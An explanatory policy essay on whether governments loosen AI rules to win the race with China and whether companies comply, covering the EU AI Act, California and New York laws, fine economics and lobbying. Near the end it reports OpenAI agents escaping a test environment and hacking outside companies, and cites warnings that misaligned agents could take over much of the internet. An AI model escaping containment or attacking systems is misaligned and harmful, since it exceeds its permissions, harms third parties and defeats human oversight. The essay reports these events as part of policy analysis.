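# Will governments relax AI regulation to win the AI race, and do companies comply better than governments hold firm?

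## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws, orders and official standards that governments use to control how companies build, test and sell AI systems. Most of it is new. The European Union published its general AI law in July 2024, and California enacted a law on the most powerful models in September 2025. During the same years, politicians began to describe AI as a race between states for AI supremacy, meaning a lead in AI large enough to give one state a lasting military or economic advantage over its rivals.

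A common claim in AI policy is that companies mostly obey the rules that bind them, but governments afraid of losing the AI race will loosen those rules so that their companies can move faster. Anyone who accepts this should worry less about firms that cheat and more about legislatures and presidents who change their minds.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) states the half of the claim about governments. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win, and thinks this belief has taken hold among policymakers worldwide since 2022. The article doesn't support the half about companies, because Abiri blames technology companies, along with politicians, for spreading the belief. Most of the article concerns whether the sacrifice works, and Abiri argues that it leaves every country less safe. But the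 claim is a prediction about what governments and companies will do, so it could be correct whether or not loosening the rules is a good idea.

The rivals in this argument are nearly always the United States and China. They build the most advanced systems, as Abiri notes, and each usually sees the other as its adversary. They are also close enough for a race to be plausible. By Abiri's figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. American officials have linked the race to regulation. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump wrote that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". According to Quartz, the White House argued in March 2026 that a patchwork of state rules would give China an advantage. The European Union also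 wants to lead in AI, but it is seldom the rival in these arguments.

### Four propositions

The claim packs together four statements, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the next.

1. Companies mostly obey binding AI rules.
2. Governments that face a rival relax their AI rules.
3. Governments weaken the rules more by relaxing them than companies do by disobeying them.
4. Rivalry causes the relaxation, and not something else, such as lobbying, the cost of the rules or a change of party in power.

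The first three propositions might hold in a country where the claim, as people usually mean it, would be wrong. For example, companies might obey every rule, and a new government might then abolish half the rules because it dislikes regulation of any kind. If it would have done the same had China had no AI industry, the AI race was not the reason.

### The main laws and bodies

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and general-purpose AI models (those usable for many tasks, such as large language models) according to their capabilities. Many of its most demanding requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or built into regulated products.

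California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) regulates frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

A US executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. It usually affects companies only through what the agencies then do. The December 2025 order, for instance, gives tasks to the Attorney General and the Secretary of Commerce and places no duty on any AI developer.

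The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for national security risks under agreements with the developers, often before public release. It had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

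### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

A binding rule is a legal duty that carries a penalty and that the party it binds cannot change alone. A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes about its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Compliance means doing what a binding rule requires. Whether companies keep their promises is only weak evidence of whether they comply, because a company may have promised only what it already meant to do, and it can withdraw the promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

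American governments of both parties have relied heavily on promises from AI companies. In September 2023 eight companies pledged internal and external security testing before release (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Three years later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), in effect conceding that it is not legally binding. CAISI's testing agreements also count as promises, since no law obliges a developer to sign one.

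SB 53 falls between a voluntary commitment and a fixed legal standard. A large developer must write its own safety framework, which it may change at any time if it publishes and justifies any material change within 30days. While a framework is in force, breaking it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only California's Attorney General may bring. Lawmakers wrote in the statute that they went beyond voluntary promises because, although the major developers already published such frameworks, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A developer can comply with SB 53 by following an undemanding framework, so compliance with this law reveals less about safety than compliance with a fixed standard would.

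### How a government can relax a rule

Comparing companies with governments is awkward because governments make the rules that companies must follow. A company that fails to do what a rule requires has broken the law, but a parliament can repeal a safety law by the proper procedure without violating anything. Governments can also exempt themselves when they write a rule. Cohen-Hadria, an expert whom Fortune (2025) interviewed, predicted that China would regulate business closely while granting itself "strong exceptions" to its own rules.

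So the thing to look for in a government is relaxation rather than disobedience. Relaxation is any government act or omission that weakens a rule. It takes five forms, which are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to submit each new model to a government test office and then wait 30 days before releasing it, or pay a fine.

Once the law is repealed, a developer may release a model as soon as it is finished. Trump did something close to this on January 20, 2025, when he revoked a mandatory Biden-era requirement. His administration restored a voluntary version 17 months later, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

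A delay keeps the law but moves its starting date. If the legislature shifts the start of the 30-day test from 2027 to 2029, every model released in between goes untested. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules now start in December 2027 for the sensitive areas the Act lists and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

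An exemption leaves the rule in force for fewer parties. The test might no longer apply to models built for the armed forces, or to developers below a certain size. *Becoming Ungovernable*, from the commentary site aicentral, describes how the proposal for the same EU amendment extended existing exemptions to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the legal category of small and medium-sized enterprises.

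Non-enforcement is the hardest form to see because the text of the law does not change. A developer releases its model on day ten and nothing happens, perhaps because the test office has three employees or because a minister has called. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish a regulator that ignores violations from one that has none to punish. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 may be an example. According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, it includes a review of actions by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. A review need not end in dropped cases, so the plan alone does not establish non-enforcement.

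An override happens when a higher level of government displaces a lower one's rule. If the 30-day test were a state law, Congress could cancel it with a federal law on the same matter, which American lawyers call preemption. This is relaxation only if the federal rule is weaker than the state's, or if there is no federal rule. In the December 2025 order, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked two advisers to draft a federal law that would displace many of them. The order is an attempt at override, but it does not cancel any state law by itself.

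### What a company can do about a rule

A developer can comply with the 30-day test by handing over its model and waiting, though a competitor may overtake the developer during that time.

The developer can evade the rule, for example by labeling a new model as an update of an old one or by giving the test office a tamer version than the one it plans to sell. Some evasion is plainly illegal and some exploits a gap in the rule's wording, and a court may need years to decide which kind it is dealing with.

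A company can lobby to have a rule shortened or dropped. Before Trump signed the voluntary federal testing order of June 2026, some industry officials pushed to cut a proposed window from 90 days to 14, and the final text allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies do not all lobby for the same outcome. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before it passed, according to another legislative analysis. Whatever the reason, this cut fits none of the five forms of relaxation because the rule did not yet exist, so a count of changes to existing laws would miss it.

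Finally, it can relocate, by training or launching the model in a country that has no such test, or by keeping it off the home market. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the contest between governments and technology companies as a game, and use "evasion" to mean moving an activity abroad while still hoping to serve customers at home. It seems better to distinguish relocation from evasion here, since a company that moves may not break any law.

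### What would count as evidence

Evasion is the only one of the nine moves that ordinarily breaks a law, though non-enforcement can too where a statute leaves an agency no discretion. Simply counting violations would therefore make governments look better than companies almost by definition, while counting weakened rules would make companies look better.

Showing that companies comply requires rules that are in force, a record of breaches, and an estimate of how likely a breach is to be discovered. All three are scarce. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's first summary of them, anonymized and aggregated, is not due until 2027. The EU's rules for high-risk systems cannot produce a record of compliance until they apply, so when governments postpone rules, they also reduce the evidence about companies. Lobbying makes compliance harder to interpret,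 since a company that helped make a rule easy to follow will probably obey it.

Relaxation by governments is easier to document, except when it takes the form of non-enforcement, because official journals publish repeals and delays. A fair count has to include new restrictions as well. For example, the EU amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also added prohibitions that apply from December 2, 2026.

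The two failures can be compared by how many days of testing each removes. If developers release ten models in a year, the invented rule requires 300 days of testing. A developer that skips one test removes 30 of them. A legislature that shortens the wait from 30 days to 14 removes 160, so one lawful amendment removes more testing than five violations. This comparison is crude, because the one model that skipped testing might have been the dangerous one. It also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether to count the loss against developers or legislators if the developers lobbied for the shorter wait. People who believe the claim will blame the legislators for agreeing. Others will call it regulatory capture, which is regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public.

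Showing that the race caused a government to relax its rules is harder still, because governments give several reasons at once. In the December 2025 order, Trump cited the race, but also the burden of 50 different state regimes on start-ups, "ideological bias" in state laws and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. A politician who wanted fewer rules anyway could use competition with China as an argument for them. In Europe, one official reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Aicentral instead traces the political push to two reports, by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, on Europe's weak competitiveness, and the two explanations may both be right.

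The rules a government loosens are probably better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. A government that feared losing the AI race should loosen the rules on frontier models first, because those models would decide the race. The EU postponed its rules for systems used in areas like hiring and credit, but its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. This suggests the EU was more concerned about unfinished standards and costs to ordinary businesses than about a Chinese breakthrough.

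## The case that governments give way before companies do

A company that breaks a binding rule can be taken to court, fined and barred from selling its product, while a legislature that repeals the rule risks none of these penalties. This is the main reason to expect governments to give way first, even if executives are no more honest than politicians.

### No authority above the state

The argument is much older than AI. In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes reasoned that a sovereign, whether one ruler or an assembly, is not subject to the laws it makes. It can repeal any law that troubles it, and Hobbes concluded that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

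In *Law for States*, the legal scholars Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) contrast ordinary domestic law with the international and constitutional law that is supposed to control the state itself. The state can use force against people and firms that disobey domestic law, but no "super-state enforcement authority" exists to make the state obey the other two. Lawyers have long said this about international law. Goldsmith and Levinson argue that it is just as true of constitutional law, because a constitutional court cannot force powerful politicians to accept an unpopular ruling.

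On how strictly a country must test AI models, there is hardly any constitutional or treaty law to enforce.

Still, governments have always been free to repeal their drug safety and clean air laws, and mostly they have kept them. Being free to loosen a rule doesn't give a government a reason to do it, so the motive has to come from the AI race. If a government keeps a costly rule and its country then falls behind, its opponents can blame the rule and the people who voted for it. Hardly anyone notices an accident that a rule prevented. And if the government drops the rule and an accident follows, it can blame the company that built the model. A cautious politician may well decide that loosening the rule is politically safer than keeping it.

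Fear of losing can have this effect even when it is mistaken. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the United States led the Soviet Union in nuclear-capable missiles but expanded its program because policymakers feared it was behind. The article warned that AI regulation would become harder to pass once "China hawks" associated slowing down with losing. By the time it was published, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had already told Congress that regulation would slow American companies to China's benefit.

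Governments can also defend looser rules more easily when they present them as national security. Critics of ordinary deregulation can ask who profits from it, but when a president loosens rules to beat "adversaries", as Trump put it in the December 2025 order, critics have to explain why they would accept a weaker country.

### When breaking a rule pays

The other half of the claim, that companies obey, depends on what happens to them if they don't. Economists have a standard way to check whether a punishment is large enough, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* of 1968. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gave a simple version: as a first approximation, what deters an offender is the probability of punishment times the punishment. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters about as much as a certain loss of $100. A firm that cares only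 about money therefore complies when

G < p × F

where G is its gain from the breach, p is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the punishment. For an AI developer, G would include the money it saves on testing and whatever it earns by releasing a model sooner.

The EU AI Act has some of the largest fines in AI law. Article 101 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A firm with €20 billion in turnover risks at most €600 million. If it sees a 50 percent chance of the full fine, its expected fine is €300 million, so a breach worth €400 million is still profitable. The chance would have to rise above two-thirds to deter that breach. A breach worth more than €600 million would be profitable even if the maximum fine were certain.

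Gains of that size are plausible in a race, where a developer could win the largest customers by being a few months ahead. Fines therefore deter companies least during a race, which is the situation the claim is about.

The fine may also be well below the cap. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 101 requires fines to be "dissuasive", but it does not list the company's gain from the breach among the factors to consider.

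New York's law on frontier developers, which takes effect in January 2027, caps penalties far lower, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). At the same 50 percent chance, a first violation would cost an expected $500,000. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour.

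A low cap also does little to discourage a company from making a bad breach worse. Stigler's example was a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. New York's penalty rises with the severity of the violation only up to the cap, so a developer that already expects to pay the maximum faces no larger penalty under this law for a worse violation.

Stigler also pointed out that frequent offenders are more likely to get caught. If each breach carries a 10 percent chance of detection, someone who commits ten has a 65 percent chance of getting caught at least once. This gives offenders a reason to break the law rarely and for large sums. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so it is well placed to do that.

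#### Who sets the chance of punishment

A legislature sets the size of the fine, but the chance of paying it depends on the regulator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example from Indian data protection law. Complying costs a firm 100 million rupees a year, while the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the assumed reputational loss is another billion. Compliance is therefore cheaper as long as the combined chance of a breach and a punishment is above 2.9 percent. The fine in this example is easily large enough to deter violations, so its effect depends on whether the regulator has the staff to find them.

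An AI regulator with enough staff may still struggle to hold firm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that firms in complex technical fields know so much more than their regulators that regulators find it hard not to defer to them.

Even a regulator that finds violations may set penalties too low to make them unprofitable. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson examined federal civil cases under the US Clean Air Act against fixed sources of pollution, such as power plants and refineries. Using the Environmental Protection Agency's own method, Atkinson calculated how much each firm had gained by not complying. In 36 percent of cases, including almost every large violation, the firm profited even after the fine. The mining company ASARCO, for example, put off about $150 million of spending at an Arizona copper smelter for years. It eventually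 paid a $4.5 million penalty and spent $9 million on local projects, but still made a net gain of about $32.5 million.

In every case where the violation was profitable, the agency could legally have imposed a larger penalty, and its own policy called for one. This is evidence against the idea that companies obey because they fear legal penalties, but it fits the idea that governments are the weaker party. However, Atkinson's cases are all violations that the government pursued, so they can't show how many firms complied.

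Firms elsewhere seem to respond to threats much as the formula predicts. Economists had noticed that companies obey environmental rules more often than the low fines would suggest, which they call the Harrington paradox. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, found that Norway's regulator credibly threatened harsh punishment for serious violations and was lenient only about minor ones. Minor violations were common, but serious ones seemed rare, which at first looked like the Harrington paradox because inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined violators.

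Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that a fine for water pollution reduced violations both at the firm that paid it and at other firms under the same regulator, while inspections had only a weak effect. One large fine under the AI Act might therefore improve compliance more than many inquiries would. Developers would probably also notice if the Commission found a serious breach and left it unpunished.

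### What besides fines could make companies comply

On these figures, a developer that cared only about fines would break some AI rules. If companies generally comply anyway, they must have other reasons, most likely market access, liability, contracts and reputation.

Losing access to a market can cost far more than a fine. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company with €20 billion in turnover earned a quarter of it in the EU, all from one model, it would lose more revenue in about a month and a half off the market than it would pay in the maximum fine. But the threat is weakened because a provider that refuses the request faces a fine under Article 101, with the same 3 percent cap. A recall would also deprive European businesses of the model, which a government afraid of falling behind would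 be reluctant to do.

People harmed by a model can sue for compensation, which may exceed any fine. New York's law does little to help them, because it creates no right for private parties to sue over violations and leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A victim would have to sue under other law and would usually need to prove that the developer caused the damage. A victim who wins still can't collect more than the company owns, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the largest disasters.

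Contracts work faster than lawsuits. A bank that buys an AI model can require the developer to obey the law and cancel the contract if it doesn't. Investors and suppliers can also demand better terms from a company they no longer trust. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of companies that had inflated their financial statements, estimates that this kind of loss, which it calls "lost reputation", was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Reputational and contractual losses are hard to separate because much of the harm from a bad reputation comes through worse contracts.

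Damage to reputation may be the best deterrent where fines are weak. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a €1 million fine with a 1 percent chance of being imposed is an expected loss of €10,000, but some firms may fear public shaming more than the fine. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found that the reputational damage to a firm's share price was on average almost nine times the financial penalty.

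However, they found this damage only when the misconduct had hurt people who traded with the firm, such as customers and investors. When it hurt third parties, the announcement of a fine raised the share price slightly, if anything. Pollution also mostly harms third parties, and *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) found no significant reputational penalty on average. A VoxEU column about the work of Armour and colleagues concludes that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties.

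This matters for AI because some rules protect a developer's customers, while others mostly protect people who aren't its customers. A developer that leaks its customers' data harms people who can take their business elsewhere. If its model helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will never have been its customers. Reputation should therefore give companies a good reason to obey rules on data security, but a much weaker one to obey rules against catastrophic misuse. AI might turn out differently, since a business customer could take any safety violation as a sign of a badly made product. Still, reputation seems to give companies the least reason to obey the rules that a race puts under the most pressure.

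### The government's second decision

The formula treats the chance of punishment as fixed, but a government can change its mind about enforcement after it sees what companies do. Lancieri and colleagues build this into their game between governments and technology companies, which proceeds in steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, the company complies or evades.
3. If the company evades, the government escalates, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion.
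4. The company can leave the market altogether, as Google and Meta did in China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with evasion by some companies, or with withdrawal. Companies are more likely to comply when they would lose more by evading, or when they fear that the government will escalate, so their choice at step 2 depends on what they expect the government to do at step 3.

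This gives the government two chances to give way, and the second can lead a company that was complying to stop. Suppose the company is again weighing a breach worth €400 million against a €600 million fine. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the Commission will discover the breach and a 90 percent chance that it will then impose the full fine. The overall chance of the fine is 72 percent and the expected fine is €432 million, so the company complies. Then a Chinese developer releases a better model, and the company begins to doubt that the Commission will punish a European company. If it now puts the chance of the full fine after discovery at 50 percent, the expected fine falls to €240 million and the breach becomes profitable without any change in the law.

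If a government loosens AI rules by failing to enforce them, companies will probably stop obeying them too. A count of violations would attribute this to the companies, but the cause would be the government's fear of losing the race, as the claim predicts. The two parts of the claim, that governments relax rules and that companies comply, are therefore most compatible when governments loosen rules openly, by repeal or delay.

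Companies also have options that fall between complying and evading. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision", and classifies the ways a firm might use it to reduce its burden under the AI Act. Avoision makes step 3 harder for the government, which has to prove a violation before it can punish one.

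Lancieri and colleagues then consider how governments compete for AI companies and investment, which lets companies play one government off against another. This could lead to many national regimes that each tolerate some evasion, to common international rules, or to one large market whose strict rules companies adopt everywhere. It could also lead to fragmentation, in which each country insists on its own rules even if companies must build separate products. In the published article, they describe a trade-off in which differences between countries' rules let companies shop around for the weakest, but incompatible rules are expensive for everyone.

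They expect fragmentation, with countries keeping control of what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure or training data, rather than a general loosening of regulation. Their main example of loosening is Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which rescinded several Biden-era safety measures. They interpret it as an attempt to attract AI investment with light regulation, which fits the claim. But they also think it moved American policy closer to the commercial interests of the country's AI industry, so lobbying might explain it as well as rivalry does. Because they don't quantify what each side gains or loses, their game can't be used to predict how often a government will give way.

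### Voters, courts and divided governments

Hardly any modern official can repeal any law at will, as Hobbes's sovereign can. A US agency can't repeal the statute it enforces, and a president can't repeal an act of Congress. Hobbes recognized this difficulty when he wrote that if someone else has the right to dissolve a parliament, they also have the right to control it. A government as a whole can free itself from its own rules, but most of the people in it, much like a company, are bound by rules they can't change alone.

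Courts can hold governments to those rules, up to a point. A judge can order an agency to do what a statute requires, and can strike down a presidential order that exceeds the president's powers. But judges rarely force an agency to bring a particular case, and they can't stop a legislature from repealing a rule unless a constitution protects it.

Goldsmith and Levinson treat it as a puzzle that constitutions work as well as they do without a higher authority over the state, but they don't conclude that law can't bind states. In a later interview, they discussed the possible answer that rivals can restrain one another without anyone above them. They compared the balance of power between states with James Madison's view of a constitution, in which the branches of government check each other.

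Some governments do have an authority above them. France can't repeal the AI Act by itself, and federal law overrides the laws of California and New York. But the higher authority may favor weaker rules, as Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws shows. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law soon after that order, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

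The governor had also bargained with the legislature for much lower penalties, New York Law Journal (2025) reported. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment then cut the maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York therefore enacted an AI law despite federal pressure but also cut its maximum penalties by 90%. The cut brought the state's law closer to California's and can be explained without competition from China.

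The argument about blame depends on voters punishing a government more for falling behind than for an accident, which seems likely as long as no serious accident has happened. After one, they would want to know who had removed the safety test. A government that thinks this far ahead has a reason to keep its rules for the models most likely to cause a disaster, even while it loosens the rules for hiring software.

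## The case that companies create the pressure to loosen rules

Companies help write the rules they later obey. If a developer lobbies to shorten the hypothetical 30-day test to 14 days and then waits the full 14, it has a perfect compliance record, and the legislature gets the blame for shortening the test.

Some critics therefore think the contrast between obedient companies and weak governments is misleading. In their view, companies press for looser rules, governments give in, and the companies then obey the rules that remain. This can happen without corruption. Companies can pay for lobbying and advertising, warn officials that strict rules will let China win, or threaten to move elsewhere. They also know far more about their models than officials do.

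### How China became an argument against regulation

Facebook had prepared a version of the argument by 2018, years before the EU passed its AI Act. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate appearance that year, which Abiri cites, called American technology companies a key national asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Zuckerberg was worried about a breakup, not AI rules, so a company can evidently use the argument against whatever regulation it faces.

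In 2021 a US government commission on AI and national security, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the country would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it did not act. Two years later Schmidt created a start-up to develop AI attack drones, according to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article published by Responsible Statecraft before the 2024 presidential election. When the same person speaks for both government and industry, it is hard to tell which is persuading the other.

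The article also describes more ordinary lobbying. Meta had spent over $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose ads called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The technology investor Marc Andreessen said Washington policymakers who favored regulating AI changed their tone when he brought up China. Shakeel Hashim, an AI policy journalist, said experienced lobbyists often talk about China "because it works".

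None of this proves that the argument works, since Andreessen is judging his own persuasiveness and lobbyists may keep using an argument that fails. But the companies do seem to choose arguments to suit the audience. They also widely used conventional economic arguments about innovation against SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. Responsible Statecraft found national security arguments especially potent at the national level.

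Abiri's best evidence comes from March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state AI laws could harm the country's competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Two months later the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without the moratorium, which never became law.

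The companies asked for an override and came fairly close to getting one, but they may also have been telling the government what it wanted to hear. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order in January, before the companies submitted anything. The order that commissioned the plan had already set the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google's submission quoted that phrase approvingly.

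In China, the idea of an AI race seems to have come from the country's leaders. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies. In 2023, regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content. Abiri cautions that outsiders can't see how the Chinese government makes such decisions, so Chinese companies may have asked for the change. Still, a government can evidently see AI as a race without an American-style lobbying campaign.

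### Threats to leave, and what officials can't see

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if its AI regulations became too burdensome, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. OpenAI stayed, and the EU passed the AI Act. But a company risks little by making such a threat, and legislators who are still drafting a law can't be sure whether it will follow through.

Anthropic gave a related warning in its March 2025 submission. It said that American developers might have to relocate overseas and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. It blamed a lack of energy, not safety rules, so the warning is poor evidence of pressure on AI safety law. It does show how rivalry strengthens a threat to relocate, because an AI developer that moves abroad might take the country's lead in the race as well as the jobs a car factory would take.

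Officials' dependence on industry expertise is harder to document because it mostly happens in private. One example became public in October 2026, after someone leaked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said federal policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's policy proposals would look like as a bill. The company wrote one and shared it with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the statement and argues that such a draft can anchor later negotiations. A congressional office can rewrite a company's draft, but it will probably debate the clauses in it more than the ones the company left out.

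### The appeal to the G20

Around the start of September 2026, American officials asked the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to avoid creating new regulatory systems specifically for AI. Michael Kratsios, a US technology adviser, presented the Carolina Principles, under which governments would apply existing law first and add rules only for "novel" problems.

The executives described in TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* disagreed, although its headline attributes the appeal to both officials and companies. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said that European regulation was holding back technology. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, urged the governments to establish safety testing for AI systems. On this occasion, the US government wanted less regulation than one of the largest American developers did.

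TechRadar, citing Reuters, reported that China had also signed up to the principles, though China had not confirmed this. If it did sign up, the appeal is hard to explain as a way of beating China, because a country gains no advantage from light rules that its rival shares. Companies that sell the same model in twenty countries would benefit from such rules whichever country was ahead. This fits the view that the race is often a cover for commercial interests, although the Trump administration may simply dislike new regulation.

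### Laboratories that asked for limits

The best evidence against the critics is that many people in the industry asked governments for restraint during 2026. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, the first frontier developer to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

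A week later, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself issued a statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

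The letter asked for less than its reception might suggest. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this ever became necessary, which a company could support without accepting any new duties.

On September 12, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up AI development, which could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

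The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States and its allies then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk, who had just criticized European regulation at the G20, was among the supporters.

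On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote. The same day, OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

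These are requests for binding rules with real costs, and they came from companies that had asked for lighter regulation 20 months earlier. But Amodei still makes the argument about China. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is close to what he told Congress in 2023. He now uses the race to argue for a coordinated slowdown rather than a unilateral stop.

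### Sincere concern or capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but companies that make small custom models can't. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on the rules, while a start-up with $20 million spends half of its revenue.

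Whether Sacks's objection succeeds depends on which models the law would cover. California's SB 53 spares smaller developers its heaviest duties, and a federal law could do the same. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, because people can download some of them and remove most of their safeguards. A law that covered those models would apply to more small companies, which would strengthen Sacks's objection.

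*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic did slow down a little. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a model that advances the frontier for research on better ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. He pointed out that a six-week delay is a lot when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that was sincerely worried but also afraid of losing its place would behave this way.

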